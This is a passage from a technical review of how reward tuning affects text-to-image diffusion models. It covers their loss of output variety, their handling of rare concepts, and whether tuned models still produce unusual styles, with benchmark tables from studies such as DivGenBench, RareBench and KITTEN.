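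Rassin and colleagues say a model has a default behaviour when at least 80% of its images share one value for an attribute, as when 98% of cookies came out round. Depending on the model, 39 to 56% of the attributes they tested had such a default. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 on "a princess at a children's party" because it consistently produced a white princess with a dress and a tiara. Larger models tended to score lower, but the 12 models also differed in their training data and design, and the team doesn't claim that size was the cause.

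### Where the habits come from

Rassin and colleagues trace many of these habits to underspecified captions in the training data. People seldom write "round cookie" under a photograph of one, because the shape seems too obvious to mention. A model trained on such photographs learns that "cookie" without a shape means a round one.

To test this, they took captions from LAION that named a subject but left the attribute open, and scored the real photographs attached to them. They then gave the same captions to three versions of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION, and generated 20 images from each. The photographs scored 0.64 to 0.65 and the generated images 0.62 to 0.68. The proportions of each attribute value also matched closely. On average, changing the value in 10 to 13% of the generated images would have made them equal. With prompts that didn't come from LAION, this figure rose to 17 or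 18%.

Rassin and colleagues describe even a score of 0.64 as limited variety, but the real photographs in this experiment scored about the same. A perfect 1 would require star-shaped cookies to be as common as round ones, which few users would expect. The experiment covers only older versions of Stable Diffusion, which were among the most varied models in the study, so it doesn't explain why FLUX.1-dev scored so much lower. In a test of reward tuning, a tuned model could draw 98% of its cookies round simply because its base model did.

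### How much variety reward tuning removes

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* has the clearest before-and-after figures, because it also tests the untuned models with the same prompts and seeds. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts about 45 common animals, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on more complex prompts that combine objects and scenes. The table gives the mean squared distance between embeddings of images from the same prompt.

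| Base model and reward | DreamSim: base | DreamSim: GRPO | DreamSim: GRPO with KL | CLIP: base | CLIP: GRPO | CLIP: GRPO with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.415 | 0.268 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| SD 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.748 | 0.425 | 0.434 | 0.268 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.647 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.213 | 0.097 | 0.109 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.647 | 0.387 | 0.403 | 0.212 | 0.142 | 0.141 |

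GRPO without a KL penalty reduced the DreamSim distance by 40 to 49% and the CLIP distance by 33 to 59%. The standard deviations for DreamSim are about 0.01 or less, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In the sample pictures, the tuned models repeat the same breeds, poses and backgrounds. Some of the base models' extra distance may have come from malformed or off-prompt images, so the loss of useful variety may be somewhat smaller than the drop in distance.

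The KL penalty, with β set to 0.001, prevented only 3 to 10% of the drop in DreamSim distance that GRPO otherwise caused. DDPO, an older reinforcement learning method, did about as badly as GRPO, leaving Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a DreamSim distance of 0.397 after training on PickScore and 0.427 after training on HPSv2. The drop also appeared on a larger set of 100 prompts, where GRPO with PickScore lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's distance from 0.751 to 0.414.

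Liu and colleagues also report that the Vendi score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 72.7 to 36.2 after GRPO with PickScore. A Vendi score can't exceed the number of images, and each prompt had only 40, so the calculation must have pooled images from several prompts. The drop therefore combines a loss of variety within each prompt with a loss of variety across prompts.

Tan and colleagues measured a smaller drop in variety between seeds with Flow-GRPO, about 23%. The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the measures and training runs differ.

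### Results without a matching baseline

Several teams report how varied their tuned models' images were but don't give the base model's score on the same measure. Their results show that collapse occurs with many models and training methods, but not exactly how much variety was lost.

Sorokin and colleagues tuned two models with ReFL, a direct backpropagation method that sends the reward's gradient through only one late denoising step. They measured variety as the mean cosine distance between the images' DINO embeddings. After training on HPSv2.1, the distance was 0.172 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.153 for SDXL. After training on PickScore, it was 0.179 and 0.122. A plot of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 run with HPSv2.1 shows variety falling steadily as the reward rises, so any distance measured after tuning depends on when training stopped. Over the same run, the faces become similar and spots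 of light recur in the backgrounds. When the team used the untuned model for only the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, the distance for this version rose from 0.172 to 0.220, which suggests that much of the loss happens early in denoising.

In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues trained with Flow-GRPO and left out the KL penalty because it slowed the gains in quality. With PickScore as the reward, the DreamSim distance ended at 0.128 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 0.138 for FLUX.1-dev. With HPSv3, a newer reward model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium kept more variety, at 0.163. These distances are far lower than the 0.376 in the table above, probably partly because distance was defined differently. If *DiverseGRPO* used 1 minus cosine similarity, its 0.128 would be 0.256 on the squared scale.

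The team also compared each tuned model's images with those of its base model using FID, which measures how far apart two collections of images are. FID was 56.2 and 68.7 for the two PickScore models and 34.0 for the HPSv3 model. FID can't replace a test of variety, because it also rises if a tuned model keeps all its variety but gives every picture a new style.

Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, compared two ways of training Stable Diffusion 2 on an aesthetic score. PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, learned from one image per prompt at a time. Their own method, LOOP, generates several images per prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. They measured the mean CLIP distance between images for each of four animals, a hippopotamus,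 an octopus, a snail and a cheetah. PPO gave the least varied images for every animal, which Gupta and colleagues interpret as mode collapse.

The comparison of LOOP and PPO has no untuned model, so it shows which method kept more variety but not how much either one lost. Four animals are also a small sample. But LOOP with four images per prompt earned higher rewards than PPO and kept more variety, so the loss of variety doesn't depend only on how high the reward is. A fair comparison of training methods should measure variety at the same reward.

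### Near-identical images from current models

Current models, as released by their developers, also produce little variety between seeds. In October 2026, Khanuja and colleagues had people type prompts into four such models, look at the results and name something they wanted to vary. They then scored sets of four ordinary samples, each generated from its own random noise. One score used TPIPS, an embedding for comparing images only on a given written attribute, such as "lighting". Another used DreamSim, which compares whole images. The table gives each rescaled Vendi score and the effective number of images it represents, out of four.

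| Model | Requested attribute | Effective images | DreamSim | Effective images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.124 | 1.37 | 0.194 | 1.58 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.143 | 1.43 | 0.228 | 1.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.202 | 1.61 | 0.315 | 1.95 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.211 | 1.63 | 0.364 | 2.09 |

On the requested attribute, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein] score about as low as a set of four images in which every pair has a similarity of 0.9. Khanuja and colleagues call the two models' samples nearly identical. However, the users chose the attribute after seeing the model's usual output, and people tend to ask for what is missing, which lowers these scores. The top of the scale is also unreachable in practice, since all four models reached only 0.35 to 0.40 even with prompts that the team's system had rewritten to spread the images apart.

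The DreamSim scores don't depend on the users' requests and can be roughly compared with the GRPO experiments. If the embeddings have length one, the squared distance of 0.376 for the tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium means an average similarity of 0.81. Four images with that average similarity have a Vendi score of at most 1.75. The same conversion gives at most 2.27 for the untuned model, reasonably close to the 2.09 that Khanuja and colleagues measured. By this estimate, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein] vary about as little between seeds as a Stable Diffusion model that has collapsed under reward tuning.

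The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is approximate. It also can't show whether reward tuning is the cause, because Khanuja and colleagues tested only the finished models. In addition, FLUX.2 [klein] was distilled to work in very few steps, and distillation can reduce variety even without reward tuning.

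## Which concepts count as rare, and what does a failure on one show?

A rare concept may be a real thing that seldom appears in the training data, such as an obscure bird, a provincial palace or a minor painting. It may also be an unfamiliar combination of familiar things. *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "a horned bearded spotted raccoon smiling". In both cases, a tuned model's failure doesn't show that tuning caused it, because the base model may never have learned the concept or may draw it from only a few seeds.

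### Counting how often a thing appears

Researchers can estimate how rare a single thing is by counting how often captions mention it. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) downloaded the captions of LAION-2B, the English part of the LAION-5B collection, and counted every word and two-word phrase. They then looked up the class names from three sets of labelled photographs: ImageNet (1,000 everyday objects and animals), CUB (200 kinds of bird) and iNaturalist (thousands of species). Each class's count includes its synonyms. They generated images of each class with Stable Diffusion and used a trained classifier to check whether the images showed the right thing.

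| Captions naming the class | ImageNet classes | Correct | CUB birds | Correct | iNaturalist species | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | 235 | 97.1% | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 509 | 94.5% | 22 | 88.2% | 7 | 79.6% |
| Under 10,000 | 256 | 52.2% | 178 | 52.0% | 7,070 | 26.9% |

Samuel and colleagues call a class rare if it has fewer than 10,000 mentions, because accuracy drops at roughly that point. The threshold comes from one older model, so it may not hold for others. The iNaturalist figure partly reflects the difficulty of the test, since the classifier recognises only 83.8% of real iNaturalist photographs.

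Counting how many captions mention a concept can overstate or understate how many pictures show it. Captions that mention a "crane" may refer to the bird or the machine, and a photograph of an okapi may have the caption "our day at the zoo". Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, therefore checked the pictures as well. They searched the captions of five training collections for 4,029 concepts taken from 27 existing test sets. They then used an image-tagging model to search the pictures for the same concepts, and counted only pairs where both the caption and the picture matched. In 5 to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

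More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the collections. Concepts that were rare in one collection also tended to be rare in others, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. Many developers don't publish their training data, so this consistency lets testers use counts from a public collection as a reasonable substitute.

Udandarao and colleagues also found that performance rises in a straight line as frequency grows exponentially. If f is the number of matching pairs, the relationship is roughly

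score = a + b · log₁₀(f),

so every tenfold increase in f adds the same b points. A concept with 1,000 pairs needs 9,000 more for one such gain and another 90,000 for the next. The pattern held for classification, image search and image generation. For image generation, however, their main plots use an aesthetic score, which doesn't show whether the subject is right. They report similar trends for scores of how well the image matches the prompt.

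The team used these counts to build "Let It Wag!", a test set of the 290 least frequent concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It has about 130,000 photographs, which they cleaned and checked by hand. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. The team also prompted three image models from the Stable Diffusion family with these concepts. Some images for "chuck-will's-widow", a nocturnal bird, showed the wrong species, and some for "ocarina", a small wind instrument, looked nothing like one.

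The CLIP result points to a risk in automatic scoring: if a tester uses CLIP to check whether an image shows a wormsnake, CLIP may not recognise one either.

### Named buildings, species and artists

To avoid this problem, testers can give the judge reference photographs. *KITTEN* (2024), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and the University of California, Merced, does this for 322 entities with Wikipedia pages, in eight domains, including landmarks and animals. Its 6,440 prompts ask for a plain photograph of an entity, or for the entity in a new place, beside other objects, in an artistic style or made of an unusual material, as in "Bandinelli Palace made of crystal". Five raters compare each image with reference photographs and score how faithfully it shows the entity, from 1 to 5. They also answer yes or no to whether the image follows the rest of the prompt.

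Stable Diffusion scored 2.51 for faithfulness, FLUX.1-dev 2.74 and Imagen 3 3.17. Instruct-Imagen, which also received reference photographs, scored 4.22 but followed the rest of the prompt in only 46.5% of cases, compared with 83.6% for Imagen 3. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Not all the entities are rare (one is the Great Pyramid of Giza), so a tester interested in rarity would need to add frequency counts.

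*KITTEN* also compared automatic scores with the human ratings. Scores from a language model that was given the reference photographs correlated fairly well with the ratings, at 0.70. The correlation was 0.51 for similarity between DINO embeddings and 0.34 for CLIP's score of how well an image matches its prompt.

Species need closer inspection, because two birds may differ only in a wing bar. In *TaxaAdapter* (2026), a vision-language model whose prompt omits the species' name describes the visible traits in each of ten generated images per species. A language model then merges the ten descriptions into one. The paper repeats this procedure on real photographs for comparison.

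The nearest equivalent for art covers artists rather than individual works. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) uses 1.95 million generated images to test whether a program can tell which of 110 artists the prompt named. Success shows that the name changed the picture consistently, but not that the picture resembles the artist's work, because a program trained on generated images can learn to recognise a model's distorted version of an artist's style.

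Some subjects are too new to appear in a model's training data. *World-To-Image* (2025) includes a test set with prompts about people, things and events from after 2024. If a base model's training data ends before then, its tuned version can't have lost these subjects.

### Composing unusual combinations

Counting captions doesn't work well for measuring how rare a combination is. With 1,000 objects and 100 attributes, there are 100,000 ways to give an object one attribute and about 162 million ways to give it three. Almost none of these appear in a caption, so nearly all the counts are zero and can't be used to tell which combinations are more unusual.

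Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rare-to-Frequent*, therefore asked GPT to write prompts that pair objects with attributes they don't normally have. The result, RareBench, has 320 prompts, 40 of each type:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | a hairy frog |
| Shape | a banana-shaped apple |
| Texture | a tiger-striped lizard |
| Action | a yawning crab |
| Complex, one object | a rainbow elephant spitting fire |
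| Several objects side by side | a hairy shark and two wigged octopuses |
| Relation | a thorny snake coiling around a star-shaped drum |
| Complex, several objects | several objects with more intricate attributes and relations |

GPT-4 classified 98.1% of these prompts as containing a rare concept, compared with 17.4% of those in T2I-CompBench, an older benchmark. Since GPT models both wrote and classified the prompts, "rare" here means whatever a language model labels as unusual. Most of the combinations are also impossible in nature. *DCR* (2026) studies combinations that are rare but real, such as a snowy beach or a rainbow at night, and finds that models often generate a more common scene instead.

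The two kinds of rarity are easy to confuse. Park and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3.0 for flower-patterned animals and found that accuracy fell as the animal became less common in LAION captions. The model may struggle with the combination, or it may be unable to draw the animal at all. To find out which, a tester can ask for each animal without the pattern. For example, if the model draws a good plain raccoon and good horns on a goat, but can't draw a horned raccoon, the problem is the combination.

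### RareBench scores

In RareBench, GPT-4o and people score how well each image matches its prompt. Park and colleagues generated one image per prompt, always from seed 42. Their method, R2F, alternates between the rare prompt and a more common one during the early denoising steps, for example between "a hairy frog" and "a hairy animal". *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports the newest scores and presents a method called CI-Diff. The table averages the language-model scores over the eight types. The ADAPT result from Lee and colleagues is in the original column because they used the same set-up.

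| Model | Original set-up | July 2026 set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 61.5 | 73.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 with R2F | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 with ADAPT | 83.1 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | – | 79.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with CI-Diff | – | 88.4 |

Scores from different papers aren't comparable. Stable Diffusion 3.0 gained 12 points between the two set-ups though the model hadn't changed, while R2F stayed level, so R2F's advantage shrank from 14 points to 1.5. Human ratings of Stable Diffusion 3.0 on the "property" prompts also differ, from 66.9 in Park and colleagues' study to 33.3 in Kang, Han and colleagues' *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025). The two papers also report the same eight GPT-4o scores for different versions of FLUX. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation*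 (2025) notes that its values may differ from published ones.

Using one seed adds uncertainty. If each of the 40 prompts in a type were scored only as right or wrong, a score near 77 would have a standard error of about 7 points. RareBench uses graded scores, which reduces the error somewhat, but R2F's 3-point lead on "shape" prompts could still disappear with another seed. To measure what reward tuning changed, a tester should run both the base and tuned models under the same conditions instead of taking the base model's score from a paper.

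### Three explanations for a failure

If a tuned model draws a zebra when asked for an okapi, the base model may never have learned what an okapi looks like. That explanation is more plausible for a rare thing than for a rare combination, whose parts the model probably knows.

Another possibility is that the model can draw an okapi, but only from a few seeds. Samuel and colleagues proposed this because models failed even on subjects with thousands of training pictures, which they expected to be enough to learn from. They suggest that training on a common subject such as dogs covers most of the possible starting noise, so almost any seed works. For a rare subject, they think training covers only a small part of that noise, so most seeds give the network an input unlike those it was trained on.

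To test the idea, they built SeedSelect, which searches for better starting noise and leaves the model's weights alone:

1. Generate an image from random noise.
2. Measure how far its CLIP embedding is from the average embedding of a few real photographs of the subject.
3. Measure how far its compressed representation is from those of the photographs.
4. Adjust the starting noise to reduce a weighted sum of the two distances, and repeat until the sum stops falling.

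Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 76.1% on the rare ImageNet classes, from 52.0% to 80.9% on the rare CUB birds, and from 26.9% to 68.8% on the rare iNaturalist species. Since the weights never changed, the model must already have been able to turn some noise into the right picture. But the results don't show how often ordinary seeds would produce that picture, because the search adapts the noise to real photographs, and the noise may carry information about them that a random seed would not. Images of extremely rare concepts, with only a few examples in LAION-2B, remained poor, which suggests that the model had not learned those concepts well enough.

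Average accuracy can't separate the two explanations either, so a tester needs the success rate for each concept. An average of 52% could mean that the model draws every rare class correctly from about half its seeds, or that it always draws about half the classes correctly and never the others.

There is similar evidence for rare combinations. Kang, Han and colleagues noticed that a model could draw a child riding a swing but not a carrot riding one. Their method, ToRA, spreads the prompt's word embeddings further apart inside the network, so that "carrot" and "riding" stay distinct, and corrects for side effects. Without training, it raised Stable Diffusion 3.0's average score on RareBench from 61.5 to 78.4. They also tested the spreading step alone by running the same prompt with 500 seeds. The step moved the embeddings toward the prompt's meaning for about 75% of seeds. For the rest,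 the image often lacked the hand shape the prompt asked for.

CI-Diff pursues the same goal with a different method. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise once for "a hairy octopus" and once for "an octopus". The difference between the estimates is roughly the contribution of "hairy", and CI-Diff adds a multiple of it to the usual update. It also uses the outline of an ordinary octopus to preserve the shape. When methods like these succeed, the model must have already learned something about the concept, despite the original failure.

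The remaining explanation is that the base model drew okapis reliably and reward tuning made them less likely. Only a comparison with the base model over many seeds can show this. The table gives invented results for one prompt and 100 seeds per model.

| Base model correct | Tuned model correct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The base model never learned the concept, or draws it from very few seeds |
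| 6 | 5 | Both models can draw it, but only from a few seeds |
| 60 | 5 | Tuning made it much less likely |

If a base model and its tuned version both draw an okapi 6% of the time, a test of the tuned model with only 20 seeds would produce no okapis 29% of the time. A tester might then conclude that tuning had removed the okapi.

Even with a drop from 60 to 5, tuning may have made the concept harder to elicit without erasing it from the model. A tester could check by applying R2F or ToRA to the tuned model and seeing whether it generates okapis again. The tester would need additional controls to show that the reward, rather than further training of any kind, caused the drop.

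### Measuring variety on rare prompts

Benchmarks of rare concepts chiefly measure whether an image matches the prompt, not whether images vary. A model that produced the same perfect hairy frog from every seed could get full marks on RareBench. Jiang and colleagues also use HPSv2, a reward model, to measure prompt match, but it would be a poor check on a model tuned to raise its HPSv2 score. Samuel and colleagues found that SeedSelect preserved variety almost fully, but they measured variety over 50,000 images from all of ImageNet, not within each rare class.

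Ordinary diversity scores can mislead in a rare-prompt test because they can count mistakes as variety, and rare prompts produce many mistakes. Park and colleagues represent an image by two numbers, one for the attribute and one for the animal. They assume that a model with few examples of furry frogs will vary the attribute far too much. In their illustration, the attribute's standard deviation is 20 when the true value is 1, but these values are assumed rather than measured. Errors can also show little variety, as when a model produces the same sunny beach for every prompt that asks for a snowy one.

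Correct images may also look alike for reasons unrelated to tuning. If nearly every training picture of a palace shows its front from the same square, the base model will probably draw that view too. Rassin and colleagues found a similar match between training photographs and generated images for everyday objects. A named painting is an extreme case. It has only one correct appearance, so low variety across repeated requests for it is not a fault.

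The remedy is to count the correct images first, then measure variety only among those. For example, a tester could generate 20 images of an okapi from each model and group them by the animal's pose, the viewpoint and the setting.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Looks among all 20 images | 12 | 3 |
| Looks among correct images | 5 | 2 |

The tuned model is more likely to produce an okapi, but its okapis are less varied, so the base model is better for someone who wants a choice of them. Counting looks among all 20 images exaggerates the loss of variety, because seven of the base model's 12 looks are wrong animals. Counting only how many images are correct would miss the loss and make the tuned model seem better in every way.

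Reward tuning can plausibly produce more correct images and fewer distinct looks at the same time. In the formula for p_opt, if every correct image scores higher than every wrong one by the same gap, the odds of a correct image increase by a factor of exp(gap/β). Going from 8 to 12 correct images out of 20 raises the odds from 0.67 to 1.5, which takes a gap of only about 0.8β. Tuning also favours the highest-scoring okapi over the others, which reduces the number of looks.

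Larger groups of images tend to contain more looks. The tuned model produced more correct images here, yet they still show fewer looks. In general, the tester should draw equal numbers of correct images at random from each model before comparing them, especially when using a Vendi score. Twenty images are also too few to show that accuracy improved, since a difference of four could easily be chance. Testing many rare concepts gives a firmer answer than testing only the okapi.

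If a model rarely succeeds, the tester may need to generate many more images. At a success rate of 5%, it takes 160 images on average to collect eight correct ones. If a model produces only one correct image, the tester can't measure its variety and should report only the success rate.

Using a classifier to check correctness can make a model seem less varied than it is, because the classifier may reject a good okapi seen from behind or drawn in ink and keep only the most typical images. Samuel and colleagues' ImageNet classifier recognised 97.1% of generated images from the most common classes but only 88.2% of real photographs across all classes. One possible reason is that generated images are more typical than real ones. Human judges with reference photographs from several angles are less likely to mistake an unusual view for a wrong animal.

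## Do reward-tuned models still produce unusual styles, artworks and subjects on request?

Reward-tuned models often still produce unusual images on request, but some do so much less reliably than their base models. The loss depends on the reward. Tuning FLUX on HPSv2.1 cut its range of art styles by as much as three-quarters in one test. Models tuned to follow complex prompts, however, showed no loss when asked for unconventional images, and one model tuned to a small team's taste handled such requests better than any related model.

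### How DivGenBench works

Chen and colleagues built the DivGenBench benchmark to measure how much range a model keeps when prompts explicitly ask for different things. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety.

| Kind | What the prompt specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Age, ethnicity, gender and facial features | An elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows |
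| Style | One of 27 historical art styles, plus a subject | A silver fire hydrant in the Rococo style |
| Layout | Two to five of one everyday object | Three boats on a white background |
| Tone | One of 18 keywords for saturation, contrast or brightness, plus a scene | Ten children on a couch, dimly lit |

Each kind has its own score. For identity, a face-recognition network turns every generated face into an embedding. The score is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings, so a lower score means more varied faces.

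For tone, a program measures each image's average saturation, average brightness and contrast. It calculates the standard deviation of each quantity over the whole set of images and adds the three results. If half the prompts ask for black and white and the model produces it, those images might have a saturation of 0 and the others 0.6, so the standard deviation of saturation would be 0.3. If every image had a saturation of 0.6 despite the prompts, that standard deviation would be 0.

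The layout score compares images from the same prompt. An object detector draws a box around each object, and the program pairs off the boxes in two images so that they overlap as much as possible. The similarity of the two images is the total overlap divided by the number of boxes in whichever image has more. The layout score is 1 minus the average similarity.

The style score uses paintings from WikiArt, an online art collection:

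1. For each generated image, find the painting closest to it in style, using an embedding designed to capture style.
2. Count how many different paintings turn up.
3. Estimate how many would turn up if the model generated unlimited images. If every painting within reach is equally likely to turn up, 800 images that match 400 different paintings imply that about 500 are within reach. If they match only 200, the estimate is about 204.
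4. Do the same with a separate set of real paintings in place of the generated images, and divide the model's estimate by this one.

FLUX gets a style score of 0.179, which means its images reach about 18% as many paintings as real art does.

None of these scores measures whether an image matches its own prompt. A model that swapped Rococo and Cubism whenever it was asked for either could still get a good style score. The layout score can also rise when a model makes mistakes. If two images show three sandwiches in the same places, their similarity is 1. An unrequested fourth sandwich in one image lowers the similarity to 0.75, which counts as extra variety. In Chen and colleagues' examples, two tuned models draw the wrong number of sandwiches, so the layout scores may understate how much diversity those models lost.

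### What tuning did to FLUX

Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with three existing methods. They ran Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which both adapt GRPO to image models, for 300 steps each, and SRPO for its recommended 20 steps. They used HPSv2.1 as the reward, first alone and then together with CLIP's prompt-match score.

| Model | Reward | HPSv2.1 score | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variance |
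|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | – | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
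| SRPO | HPSv2.1 + CLIP | 0.310 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |

When HPSv2.1 was the only reward, Flow-GRPO raised the reward score the most and lost the most variety on all four measures. Its style coverage fell by 75% and its tonal variance by 59%. DanceGRPO raised the score almost as much, but its style coverage fell by 27% and its tonal variance by 37%.

Both models also followed ordinary instructions less well than FLUX. On GenEval, which uses an object detector to check for requested objects, numbers, colours and positions, FLUX scored 0.663, DanceGRPO 0.522 and Flow-GRPO 0.517. This makes it more likely that the two models produced a narrower range of styles and tones because they didn't follow the requests, which the DivGenBench scores alone can't establish.

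Adding CLIP to the reward reduced most of the losses. Flow-GRPO kept a style coverage of 0.133, and its faces were slightly more varied than the base model's. But its HPSv2.1 score also rose less, so part of the improvement may come from optimizing that reward less. DanceGRPO's style coverage was lower with CLIP than without it.

SRPO increased style coverage, but it didn't raise the HPSv2.1 score above the base model's with either reward. Its results show that further training can leave a model's range intact, but not that a model can gain as much reward as Flow-GRPO did without narrowing.

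Human evaluators also saw less variety from the reward-tuned models. Chen and colleagues asked 20 people which of five models best showed the requested variety without repetition. For tone, they chose untuned FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

The fifth model, which used Chen and colleagues' own remedy, got the best score on every DivGenBench measure. The same team made the benchmark and the remedy, so the two may share assumptions about what matters, and the remedy needs testing elsewhere. The comparison between FLUX and its GRPO versions doesn't involve the remedy, but it depends on how the team trained those versions and covers only one base model. The table also has no margins of error.

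### Named characters

DivGenBench has no prompts for named characters. The failures on "Big Chungus" and "Iron Man" are hand-picked examples from a different prompt set. The same is true of a third failure, in which the tuned models couldn't combine all the requested features of an Indian goddess in a night-time anime style.

Reward tuning may also skip obscure subjects. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tuned FLUX.2 [dev], a newer and larger model, on prompts from real users. Before training, they filtered out prompts that centred on niche named entities. Training therefore did not directly reward the model for drawing those subjects correctly, and any change in its ability to do so would be a side effect of training on other prompts.

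### Requests for unconventional images

A user may want a picture that most people would call bad, such as a blurred photograph, a design with clashing colours or an ugly scene for a satire. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, tested whether tuned models follow such requests. They used a language model to rewrite 300 ordinary image captions so that each asked for two to four qualities that reward models usually penalise, such as poor lighting, dull colour or a cluttered background.

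Each image model generated one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. A vision-language model then judged which picture better fitted the rewritten caption. The image model succeeded if the judge chose the picture made from the rewritten caption, and ties counted as failures. In a check on 40 cases with 18 people, the judge agreed with them 85% of the time under this rule.

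The last column of the table shows how much the rewritten caption lowered the image's HPSv3 score. HPSv3 scored both images against the original caption, so a larger drop means the model moved further from a conventionally attractive image.

| Model | Tuned toward | Success rate | Change in HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | (base of the next two) | 56.0% | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 36.3% | −1.1 |
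| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 59.7% | −2.8 |
| Flux Krea | The Krea team's own taste | 78.3% | −4.4 |
| SDXL | (base) | 71.7% | −4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | General aesthetics | 58.0% | −4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | (base of the next two) | 70.7% | −5.2 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | Correct objects and positions | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | PickScore | 68.7% | −2.8 |
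| Nano Banana | Not disclosed | 99.0% | −9.4 |

DanceFlux, a version of FLUX tuned with DanceGRPO, did no better with the request than without it about 64% of the time. The base model did the same 44% of the time, so tuning accounts for about 20 percentage points of the failures, a difference far too large to be chance. Even when asked for an unattractive picture, DanceFlux produced images that averaged 12.8 on HPSv3, higher than the 12.2 that FLUX.1-dev averaged on ordinary captions.

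Playground 2.5, which Guo and colleagues treat as an aesthetics-tuned relative of SDXL, also succeeded less often than SDXL. The two models tuned to follow prompts did slightly better than their base models, which suggests that the aesthetic part of a reward causes the problem, rather than reward training in general.

The captions are a severe test because a language model built them from randomly chosen defects, and few users would ask for some of the results. The success rates can therefore rank models, but they don't estimate how often real users are disappointed. Nano Banana, a closed Google model from 2025, succeeded 99% of the time, so the captions can be followed.

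### The null result for PickScore

Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore lowered its success rate from 70.7% to 68.7%. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.57). With 300 captions, the test could easily miss a drop of a few points, but a loss as large as DanceFlux's would have been obvious.

The tuned model responded more weakly to the rewritten captions, which lowered its HPSv3 score by 2.8 points, compared with 5.2 for the base model. The success rate doesn't capture this difference, because a picture only has to fit the request better than the ordinary picture does. A slightly dull photograph counts as a success even when the user asked for a very dull one.

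After PickScore tuning, the model was therefore about as likely as before to move in the requested direction, but it moved less far. This loss was milder than DanceFlux's, although both models were tuned with rewards based on people's preferences.

### Flux Krea as a counterexample

Flux Krea is also tuned on preferences, yet it had the highest success rate in the FLUX family. Black Forest Labs calls it "opinionated" and says it was trained to produce realistic, diverse images without oversaturated textures. The company reports that the model matches closed models in human preference tests, so its success with unusual requests didn't come at the expense of broad appeal.

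Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations. The Krea team tuned the model to its own taste instead of an average of many people's, which may have left more room for unusual looks. The team also started from flux-dev-raw, an earlier, less refined version, whereas FLUX.1-dev had probably already received some aesthetic tuning.

The comparison is hard to interpret because Krea's tuning started from a different model, flux-dev-raw, which Guo and colleagues didn't test. If flux-dev-raw would have succeeded 90% of the time, the tuning made it worse at unusual requests, but if it would have succeeded 60% of the time, the tuning helped. The result still rules out the claim that every preference-tuned model handles such requests badly.

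Krea's next model comes in two versions. Krea AI's *Krea 2* page describes the untuned RAW version as diverse and malleable and recommends it to developers who want to train it further, but gives no measurements of that diversity.

### Cleaning up an image that was already right

DanceFlux might fail because it can't produce an unconventional picture when it starts from random noise. To test this, Guo and colleagues had DanceFlux and Flux Krea start from pictures that Nano Banana had successfully made from unconventional captions, and redraw them using the same captions. Both models made the pictures more conventional, but DanceFlux changed them more, raising their HPSv3 scores by 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 for Flux Krea.

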